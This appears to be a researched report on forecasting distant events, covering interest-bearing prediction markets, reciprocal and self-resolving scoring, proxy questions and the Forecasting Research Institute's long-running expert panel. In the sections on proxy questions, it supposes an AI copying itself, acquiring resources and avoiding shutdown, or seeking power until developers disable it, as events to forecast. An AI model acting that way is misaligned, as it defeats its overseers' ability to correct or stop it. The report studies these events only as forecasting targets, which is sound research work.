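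Both platforms calculate interest on a position's current value, so a trader can earn less than the formula assumes if the price falls. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, so the trader earns interest on $250 instead of the original $500. Interest at savings-account rates also does little to compensate people who would otherwise buy stocks. If the trader in the ten-year example could expect 10% a year from the stock market, Kalshi's 3.50% would only narrow the range from 4–65% to 5–59%.

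It is too early to tell from real markets how well interest works over long periods, because the first ten-year question to pay interest from start to finish can't resolve before October 2034. Maresca therefore ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. The traders received imperfect evidence about an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. They could bet on the event, buy a safe asset paying 4% a year, or buy a risky asset with an expected return of 10%.

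| Simulated market | Average error in final price (percentage points) | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves in 4 days, no interest | 2.0 | 75% |
| Resolves in 2 years, no interest | 2.8 | 17% |
| Resolves in 2 years, 4% interest | 2.1 | 62% |

The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of error, while a theoretical model had predicted about 6. Interest removed around 83% of the added error. Maresca suspects that earlier studies overstated the problem because distant questions are often harder as well as slower to pay out. But the simulation probably understated the harm of long waits, since it left out cautious traders, who had hardly used the market in trial runs. The drop in participation may matter more than the error, because a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

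Evidence from real platforms is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain shares trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and that Kalshi's discount grows less as the wait gets longer, but the platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules. They see no clear change on Polymarket after its rewards began, and suggest the rewards could even backfire. A trader who holds both YES and NO in an eligible market earns 4% at little risk, and may then demand a higher return before betting in markets without rewards.

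In Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a trader who founded a company that makes trading tools compares two Polymarket markets. One, on JD Vance winning the 2028 election, pays interest, and it took about $600,000 of trading to move its price by a tenth of a percentage point. The other, on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, pays none, and $30,000 would have bought every NO share on offer. The trader attributes the difference to interest, but a presidential election would probably attract more money than a single football team anyway.

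Platforms can also release money before a question resolves. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Someone who owns NO shares in both A and B is certain to receive $1, and will receive another if C happens. Polymarket lets traders in some markets exchange the pair for $1 now and a YES share in C, so less of their money is tied up. Gebele and Matthes find that prices of near-certain shares stay closer to $1 in these markets, especially those with many outcomes. A market on when AGI will arrive could use the same design, with one outcome for each period. Lending traders part of their stake would also free up money, but the lender would lose money if a bet failed and the borrower couldn't repay.

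If stakes on technology questions stayed at $1 million, paying 4% interest on them would cost $40,000 a year. A donor could cover that modest sum, although people dispute whether forecasting deserves charitable money.

### What the money is on

Very little of the money on the large markets is bet on technology. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) breaks down trading on Kalshi and Polymarket since July 2024. Four Pillars, a research firm, gives a similar breakdown of open interest, the value of bets not yet settled.

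| Subject | Kalshi, share of trading | Kalshi, share of open interest | Polymarket, share of trading | Polymarket, share of open interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 46% | 39% | 21% |
| Crypto | 7% | 2% | 20% | 13–15% |
| Politics | 4% | 41% | 32% | 54% |

Politics makes up a much larger share of open bets than of trading, particularly on Kalshi. Most of the gap probably comes from how fast the money moves, though the trading figures also cover almost two years while the figures for open bets are a snapshot. A dollar bet on tonight's game can be bet again tomorrow and counted again, while a dollar bet on the next election may sit for two years and be counted once. Trading volume therefore exaggerates how much people prefer questions that resolve soon.

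Platforms also earn more from questions that resolve soon, because traders can bet the same money again. The brokerage app Robinhood earned $173 million from event contracts on $16.4 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). That is about one cent per dollar traded. At this rate, a dollar bet left untouched for ten years brings in about one cent, while a dollar bet on a new game every week brings in about $5 over the same period.

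Sport has driven most of the recent growth. Combined monthly trading on the two platforms rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, as Radde (2026) reports in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*. Gouker puts Kalshi's third-quarter trading at about $142 billion, nearly half of it in parlays, which combine several bets into one.

In the week of 12–18 January 2026, the "Science and Technology" category had just $1.8 million of Kalshi's $2.15 billion in trading, or about 0.1%, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket Break Records in $5.9B Week for Prediction Markets*. The category covers questions of every length, so those due in ten years or more made up only part of that trading. Adding the whole "Companies" category, which might include some questions about AI firms, raises the share to only 0.2%.

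Traders sometimes bet on distant events. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) shows that by early November 2026 they had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 US presidential race, more than the $2.7 billion on all the elections of 2026. The figure may overstate the money spent, because Pew's usual measure counts every share at the $1 it could pay, even a one-cent share in a hopeless candidate. But the election was only two years away, not ten, and a presidential race produces news every week, so traders can hope to sell at a profit long before election day, while a question about brain emulation offers few such chances.

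### Points, rankings and prizes

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so they don't forgo interest while they wait for a question to resolve. But they do put in time that they could use on other questions. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason to answer honestly, but not to choose one question over another. Someone who researches a new one-month question every month will have 120 results after ten years, and will have been climbing the rankings almost from the start. Someone who put the same hours into ten-year questions will only then get their first score. A prize for one season's forecasts can reward only forecasts on questions that resolve in time to be counted.

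One experienced forecaster spent several months predicting and updating every Metaculus question that would resolve within a year and a half to climb the leaderboard, and later wished they had spent the time carefully researching a few important ones. Most platforms gave important and trivial questions roughly equal weight in their scoring.

Competition also discouraged people from explaining their forecasts. After sharing reasons for a forecast, the same forecaster noticed other people moving towards it, which made it harder to stay ahead of them. In a well-funded Metaculus tournament on AI progress, few participants left comments until the organisers required three from each, and then most wrote very short ones. Each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters.

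This forecaster concluded that crowds are usually better used on near-term questions. Rewards work better when they come soon, and forecasters can learn from quick results where they went wrong. Near-term questions can also show whose view of the world is more accurate. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 and someone who expects it after 2100 could look for an event in the next year or two that they disagree about. A good forecast of the arrival date may take as much work as Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, and volunteers are unlikely to do that much work for points.

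The argument that short-range questions give forecasters better incentives is strong, but the argument that they settle disputes is weaker. Even the best short-range question was expected to barely narrow the disagreement between FRI's worried and sceptical forecasters.

Other Metaculus users reply that distant questions don't need much effort. If little changes from month to month, a forecaster can make an estimate in a minute and revisit it only occasionally. A question due in a hundred years can't affect anyone's ranking, so nobody gains points by gaming it, and in these users' experience people nearly always enter what they believe. Someone might still skew a forecast to be able to report that "Metaculus thinks" something, but that is mostly a danger on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters.

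A forecaster can probably update a well-founded estimate in a minute, but not form one. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did well spending about a minute on each country, but they already knew the subject. Metaculus' question on general AI shows that a famous question can attract many forecasters without quick rewards, but it doesn't show how many of them did any research.

Platforms could make that research more worthwhile by giving important questions more weight or their own leaderboard, or by using scores that need no outcome. They could also pay for explanations that lead other forecasters to change their estimates. Organisers can judge those explanations within weeks, even if the question won't resolve for fifty years.

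## Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

To score a forecast before the outcome is known, researchers have to compare it with something available sooner. They have tried using other people's forecasts, and they have looked for events in the next few years that would change forecasters' minds about the distant question. Both approaches can give feedback decades early, but a forecaster who is right about the future can still score badly.

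### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal scoring* pays skilled forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can settle in time, including questions about the far future. The organisers recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two separate teams. Each person's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median grows.

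Suppose both teams estimate the chance that a technology will exist by 2060, and the five members of the second team answer 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 60%, giving a median of 25%. Someone on the first team who said 20% gets a penalty of (0.20 − 0.25)² = 0.0025. A teammate who said 40% gets (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225, nine times as much. The organisers can calculate both penalties on the day forecasting closes.

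The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to try hard. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, their only chance of winning is to do it too.

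A simple model shows when honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. Her best report is

*f* = (*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the average she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*)

If everyone has evidence of the same kind and quality, a forecaster has no reason to think the others' average will be higher or lower than her own estimate. The two terms are then equal, and she reports what she believes. A bigger prize also encourages more research, because careful estimates tend to be closer together.

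The argument fails when a forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose she has read a sound study in a language that few people understand, and it raises her estimate from 25% to 60%. She expects the other team's median to stay at 25%, and it does. If she is scored on how close she comes to that median, she does better by reporting 25% than by reporting 60%, even though the technology later arrives and 60% proves closer to the outcome.

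| Her report | Reciprocal penalty | Brier score after 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (what she believes) | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 25% (what she expects others to say) | 0 | 0.56 |

She loses money by reporting correct evidence. If she cared equally about the truth and the prize, her best report would be 42.5%, which still leaves out half of what she learned.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each person's chance is only 1%, the chance that they all miss it rises to 61%. Anyone who does find it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the team's median forecast.

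The same problem can arise without secret evidence, when one forecaster interprets public facts better than the rest. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, which it later won. A superforecaster who had said 50% would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the 0.95 for saying 2.3%. But scoring against the group's figure would have given the 50% forecast a penalty of 0.23.

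Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers would be known within four weeks. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. One randomly chosen group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for five $100 prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that a random draw would decide its prizes.

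The table shows errors in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy. Even the unscored group's median is below zero, because a few very bad forecasts raise that average.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
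| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecasts, participants under reciprocal scoring did about as well as those who competed on accuracy, and both groups beat the unscored group. When participants also had to estimate how wide the range of outcomes was, those under reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than those who competed on accuracy (*p* = 0.03).

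This is good evidence that predicting experts' forecasts can motivate people as much as predicting events, but weaker evidence that the method would work for a question about 2060. Anyone could look up the facts, so few participants would have had private evidence to hide. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy on the real outcomes, which gave them a reason to stay close to the truth. In a long-range tournament, by contrast, two teams would each be trying to predict the other's forecasts.

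In a second study, which was closer to that situation, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted one another's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths, with and without eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The forecasters converged on a ranking of the policies that Karger and colleagues think stands up well in hindsight. But because the forecasters were paid to agree, their agreement alone is poor evidence of accuracy.

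Reciprocal scoring also makes cheating easier. Friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the research. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on each team, using more than two teams, and scoring people against randomly chosen individuals. To discourage laziness, organisers could require regular contributions to team discussions and have outside judges rate the reasoning. These measures would probably catch people who do no work but would not help an honest forecaster whose whole profession shares a mistake.

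### Settling on a later forecast

Another approach is to score forecasters against someone who forecasts later. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which participants forecast one at a time, after seeing all earlier forecasts. The market has some chance of closing after each forecast. When it closes, it pays all but a few participants based on how close their forecasts were to the final one.

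If a participant reports *p* and the final forecast is *q*, the score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

Scores closer to zero are better, and for any *q* the best report is *p* = *q*. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so Srinivasan and colleagues treat that person's forecast as a stand-in for the truth. If an earlier participant expects later ones to use all the evidence well, her best prediction of the final forecast is her own current belief.

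Random closing means participants can't be sure how many people will forecast after them. With a 10% chance of closing after each report, there is a 90% chance that at least one more person will forecast and a 59% chance that at least five will.

The forecaster with the untranslated study has a better chance of scoring well here than under reciprocal scoring, because later participants see her report, but her score depends on whether they believe her.

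| Final forecast | Her score if she reports 60% | Her score if she reports 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (others accept her evidence) | −0.69 | −0.89 |
| 25% (others ignore it) | −0.81 | −0.56 |

A market like this could close within weeks, so participants wouldn't have to tie up money for decades. But the argument for it is theoretical and depends on later participants responding sensibly to what they see. If everyone expects the next person to copy the current number, copying is the safest choice. Under this formula alone, participants could also gain by agreeing to exaggerate. If everyone reported 99%, each would score about −0.06, compared with −0.61 if they all honestly reported 70%.

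*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, objects that "market" is the wrong word because participants trade only with an automated market maker. It is more critical of settling an ordinary market at its own final price. A share in that market has no underlying value, so traders can only bet on what other traders will pay, as in a bubble.

The review describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to predict 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so the market shows little about what people do when they know that no answer is coming.

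In *SAVE 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose repeated payments over the life of a long-range question. Their Save 2050 platform would collect forecasts about the decades up to 2050 from people and AI systems. Language models would turn vague predictions into precise claims with dates and sources. The platform would then score each claim at regular intervals, using nearer-term indicators and forecasters' current consensus.

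Long-range forecasts could be scored like positions in a futures market, where traders settle gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. Suppose a trader bets against an event in 2050 when the consensus is 30%. If the consensus rises to 60% after a year, the trader loses 30 cents on each one-dollar share. If it then falls to 20%, the trader gains 40 cents a share. Traders could also sell their positions, so nobody would have to hold one until 2050.

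Frequent settlement gives forecasters early feedback, but one who is right about 2050 can still run out of money by 2035. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise and sentiment can dominate the price of a claim about 2050 for years, because it has no outside price to match in the meantime. The price of a wheat future, by contrast, has to match the price of actual wheat on the delivery date, so traders can profit by correcting it beforehand.

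They would add an "artificial anchor" by scoring people on how their answers relate to other people's. One method they cite, the Bayesian truth serum, asks participants for their own answer and a prediction of what everyone else will say. Karger and colleagues describe a related method called choice matching, in which participants also receive credit for how well others who chose the same answer predicted the whole group's responses. Honest answers score best under certain assumptions, including that participants share expectations about how common each type of person is.

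Save 2050 is a proposal, and some of its goals conflict. Zhang and colleagues worry that AI forecasters built on similar models will share the same errors, so they want to reward forecasters whose views are less correlated with the rest. But scoring forecasters against the consensus gives them a reason to move towards it. The plan to keep provisional scores separate from scores based on facts is sensible, because it would at least show how much of a forecaster's reputation came from agreeing with the consensus.

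### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

Organisers may not need a final score for every forecast if they can work out early whom to trust. The usual method requires many forecasters and many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Organisers can't select forecasters early this way if the questions take ten years to resolve.

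Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2025) found that full accuracy scoring speeds up the discovery of skilled forecasters. Faster discovery is useful because skill tends to last. In a talk on rating forecasters in real time, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) identified past accuracy as the most consistent predictor of later accuracy, ahead of reasoning ability and a habit of revising beliefs in small steps.

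When forecasters have no record yet, their agreement with others can serve as an early signal of accuracy. An organiser can average each person's distance from the crowd's median across all open questions and favour the people with the smallest averages. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups, and even single forecasters, chosen in this general way later came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. Choosing people based on their predictions of what others believe also worked.

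Identifying the best forecasters early could save thousands of hours. Suppose 1,000 people each spend an hour a month on questions due in 2050. If the organisers need nine months to find the best 20, the group will have spent 9,000 hours by then. If they could find them after one month and ask only those 20 to continue, the total over the same nine months would be 1,160 hours. They could use the other 7,840 hours for deeper research, or to keep the 20 forecasters involved for decades.

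Scoring forecasters by how close they are to the median can pick the wrong people, because someone who sees a technological change before everyone else will be far from the median and look unskilled. The persuasion tournament's results suggest that short-run accuracy isn't a reliable guide to long-run judgement either. Early scores are probably most useful for dropping careless or badly informed forecasters, and organisers could keep a few dissenters who argue their case well, whatever their scores.

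### Choosing questions that resolve sooner

A *proxy question* resolves soon and is chosen because its answer gives evidence about a distant question. Forecasts are scored against what actually happens, so forecasters can't earn a good score by copying one another. It is hard to find events that are both reasonably likely and informative.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from the fact that the two possibilities must average out to her current view:

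0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

Alice therefore expects to move by 8 points with probability 0.35 and by 4.3 points with probability 0.65, an average change of about 5.6 points. Events that would change her mind completely but almost certainly won't happen add little to this average.

For their main measure, the *value of information*, Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms, because they consider a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The size of a change from an old belief *b* to a new belief *a* is

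*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)]

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's change is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. If an oracle told Alice whether the catastrophe would occur, the value would be 0.217. Her proxy question is therefore worth about 2% as much as a perfect answer, although a change of 5.6 points seems large.

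To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. A *conditional tree* is a diagram whose branches show how each event would change the probability of what follows. In their invented example, learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the estimated chance of infection, and then learning that the person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. An initial estimate of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

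Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then suggested events that could shift the estimate, usually at three dates before then. Each event needed at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The interviewee chose the most useful events and re-estimated the risk assuming each one happened. A separate team then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria.

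McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each question would change their minds. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). The table shows some of the highest-scoring questions from each source.

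| Question | Source | Value, as a share of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections or other basic services? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will AI developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | Platforms | 0.27% |
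| Will someone emulate a brain? | Platforms | 0.23% |

The comparison shows that the number of people answering a question is a poor guide to how much they could learn from it. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the popular questions were not written to predict extinction. A brain emulation, for example, could matter a great deal even if forecasters learned nothing from it about the risk of extinction.

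The ratings are also not very robust, because they came from only eight people, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk and spent no more than a minute on each judgement. The process also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 detailed questions to write. To reduce this, McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work.

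A larger uncertainty is whether forecasters know how they would react to an event. They may say that it would triple their estimate, then find reasons to dismiss it when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues want to check this as questions resolve in 2030. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using forecasters' predictions of one another's judgements to rate questions, explanations and ways of reducing risk. This could improve the ratings sooner, but it would bring back the pressure to agree.

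Some of the questions are now open to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks forecasters to estimate the risk of extinction, the chances of four nearer events, and how the extinction risk would change depending on how each event turns out. The series runs until July 2100, but long before then forecasters can start comparing how they update their extinction estimates after an event with how they said they would.

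### What would change the minds of sceptics and worried experts

A proxy question can inform two people without bringing their forecasts closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measure how much an answer should narrow a disagreement. In their ideal example, Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic transformation by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the transformation is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so by 2030 they would almost entirely agree.

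The real disagreement between sceptical and worried forecasters in FRI's spring 2023 project was much harder to resolve. They argued about catastrophe by 2100, which could mean extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Each side had 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

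Participants debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each person summarised the other's view. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas for questions that might change their minds. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts, meant to take about ten minutes each, and asked for longer forecasts, of about an hour each, on the four most promising.

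One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the worried group was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive result would make the sceptics more worried, because they gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. A negative result would reassure the worried group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

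The expected narrowing of about one percentage point is 5.35% of the disagreement between the median pair of opponents on this measure. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question could explain roughly 5–10% of the difference between the groups. They didn't ask how people would react to several results together, so the percentages for different questions can't simply be added up. Many of the events are probably related, so a second surprise might add little to what people learned from the first.

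The questions were somewhat better at informing people individually. For the median worried participant, the most valuable question was worth 5.29% of a perfect answer, and for the median sceptic 9.53%. Even the second figure reflects only a small change in belief. A sceptic who started at 1% would produce it by moving to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.4% if it didn't.

Sceptics with very low estimates can't expect their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because that possibility alone would make their current estimate higher than 0.1%. Similarly, if both sides of the debate had known of a likely event that would settle most of their argument, they would already have taken it into account and disagreed less.

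The median participant in each group expected to learn little from popular questions about whether AI would speed up US economic growth by 2030, or write academic articles and popular apps on its own. Sceptics were interested in new weapons that could cause extinction and in AI's influence on elections, while worried participants were interested in war between major powers. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether people they trusted (superforecasters for the sceptics, respected AI safety researchers for the worried group) changed their minds.

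The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, but some of that drop came from outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than before. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) found that some academics do change their beliefs when they work with their opponents. About 34% of respondents said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

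Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since both groups could summarise each other's main arguments fairly well. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed to the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Most of the proxy questions resolve in 2030, when both groups will learn whose short-range forecasts were better. They have not agreed on how much that result should count towards a forecast for 2100.

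## Panels and surveys that ask the same questions for years

In FRI's conditional questions, people predict how a future event would change their minds, and a repeated survey can record whether their minds did change. If the same people answer the same question every year, researchers can see whose answers changed and by how much, decades before anyone can score them. A fixed schedule also makes it easier to keep a long-range question going. Once organisers have promised another round and budgeted for it, nobody has to argue again for a question about 2040 in a year when the public has lost interest.

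Repeated answers also allow a rough check on accuracy before the outcome is known. Someone who says 40% today but fully expects to say 50% next year should say 50% now, so a careful forecaster's revisions shouldn't go in a predictable direction. A single rise in a group's estimate may only reflect surprising news. But if each revision were as likely to go up as down, the chance of five rises in a row would be 1 in 32. A longer run would suggest the group keeps underreacting to news. The check works for probabilities and averages, but only loosely for median dates.

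Comparisons across years depend on keeping the same people and the same wording. Suppose half of a 100-member panel rates AI's future impact at 9 out of 10 and the other half rates it at 7, for an average of 8. If 25 of those who answered 7 drop out, the average rises to 8.33, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Building a panel that lasts

FRI launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans roughly monthly surveys for at least three years. Most earlier surveys of AI experts chose whom to invite from computer science conference proceedings. FRI wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it drew up lists in four fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The lists included highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at leading AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes.

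| Field | Names on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

FRI also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and another 172 whom invitees had recommended. In total, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public completed at least one of the first three surveys.

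The people who agreed to take part differed from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. FRI corrects for this by weighting the answers. If it adjusted for one trait at a time, a participant with ties to effective altruism would count as half a person (14/28) and a laboratory employee as 2.25 people (18/8), but the actual procedure adjusts for several traits together. Murphy and colleagues report that weighting made no meaningful difference to the main results. However, weighting can't correct for laboratory employees who joined thinking differently from colleagues who declined, and if they do, it gives those unrepresentative participants more influence.

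FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. It pays for each completed survey, so people who leave early give up the rest. It also awards prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. If everyone completed twelve surveys, the basic payments would total about $870,000 a year, not counting prizes and staff. Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls funded the work.

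Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Superforecasters spend about twice as long and are paid half as much. FRI dropped the teams because months of team debate had settled little in the persuasion tournament, and it now asks each person for a single private forecast on each question.

Even so, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and then by 4% between the second and third. If it kept falling by 4% a month, only about 19% of the original number would still be answering in the 36th wave. Murphy and colleagues intend to monitor dropout for this reason, and to check whether the people leaving have different opinions from those who stay.

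Many questions cover several dates. One on hiring at technology companies covers 2026, 2030 and 2040, and others include 2027. On another question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Three years of surveys would produce roughly 200 questions. FRI hopes to learn whether the people who forecast best on the early dates also agree with one another about the later ones. It found no such link in the persuasion tournament, but LEAP should give a much more precise answer.

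The planned three years end in mid-2028, before the 2030 forecasts come due and long before the 2040 ones. FRI can find the 2030 employment figures without a panel, but it will still need staff to collect them, score the forecasts and contact the winners. To score some other forecasts, FRI will have to survey the panel again. For example, it asked members to predict what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid.

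### Nine months of changing minds

Murphy and colleagues had planned to start repeating questions in the second year. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated one slightly early, in the eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, participants forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans. Participants spread 100% across the levels, so someone who gives 50% to Level 7 and 50% to Level 8 has an average of 7.5.

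Both waves were answered by 264 experts and superforecasters. At most 399 people answered the first wave, so at least 66% of first-wave respondents also answered the second. The table shows the averages for people who answered both.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

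About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Two separate surveys with different samples could have found the same small rise in the average, but they would not have shown that many people had become less impressed with AI. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% in the first wave to 53% in the eighth. The most common choice among superforecasters also moved, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

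The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Nine months of events, without any discussion, narrowed it more than months of debate about AI risk had in FRI's earlier projects. The comparison isn't exact, because people may find it easier to change their minds about AI's importance than about whether it will kill everyone. The superforecasters' larger revision was probably justified, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

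Repeating the questions once can't show whether the panel is still underreacting. If the average forecast rises again in each of the next two repeats, readers should start adjusting the panel's forecasts upward.

The eighth wave also included a question about when AGI will arrive, which gives later waves a starting point. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

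The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, which has a 20% chance of not happening. Someone who held all of these median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance by 2050 and a 0.8 × 75% = 60% chance by 2065, with the overall chance reaching 50% in about 2057. The Metaculus estimate for general AI, which uses a different definition, is 2030.

### When the question changes or expires

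Small changes in how people describe a question can create a false trend. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 23 out of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of them will. FRI corrected the wording after readers objected. If another survey had then asked for the probability of rapid progress and found 35%, comparing it with the original 23% would have suggested a rise that might never have happened.

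The AGI question poses a similar risk. In a footnote to its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as exceeding "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Anyone repeating the question in 2035 will need the original questionnaire, because the summaries differ.

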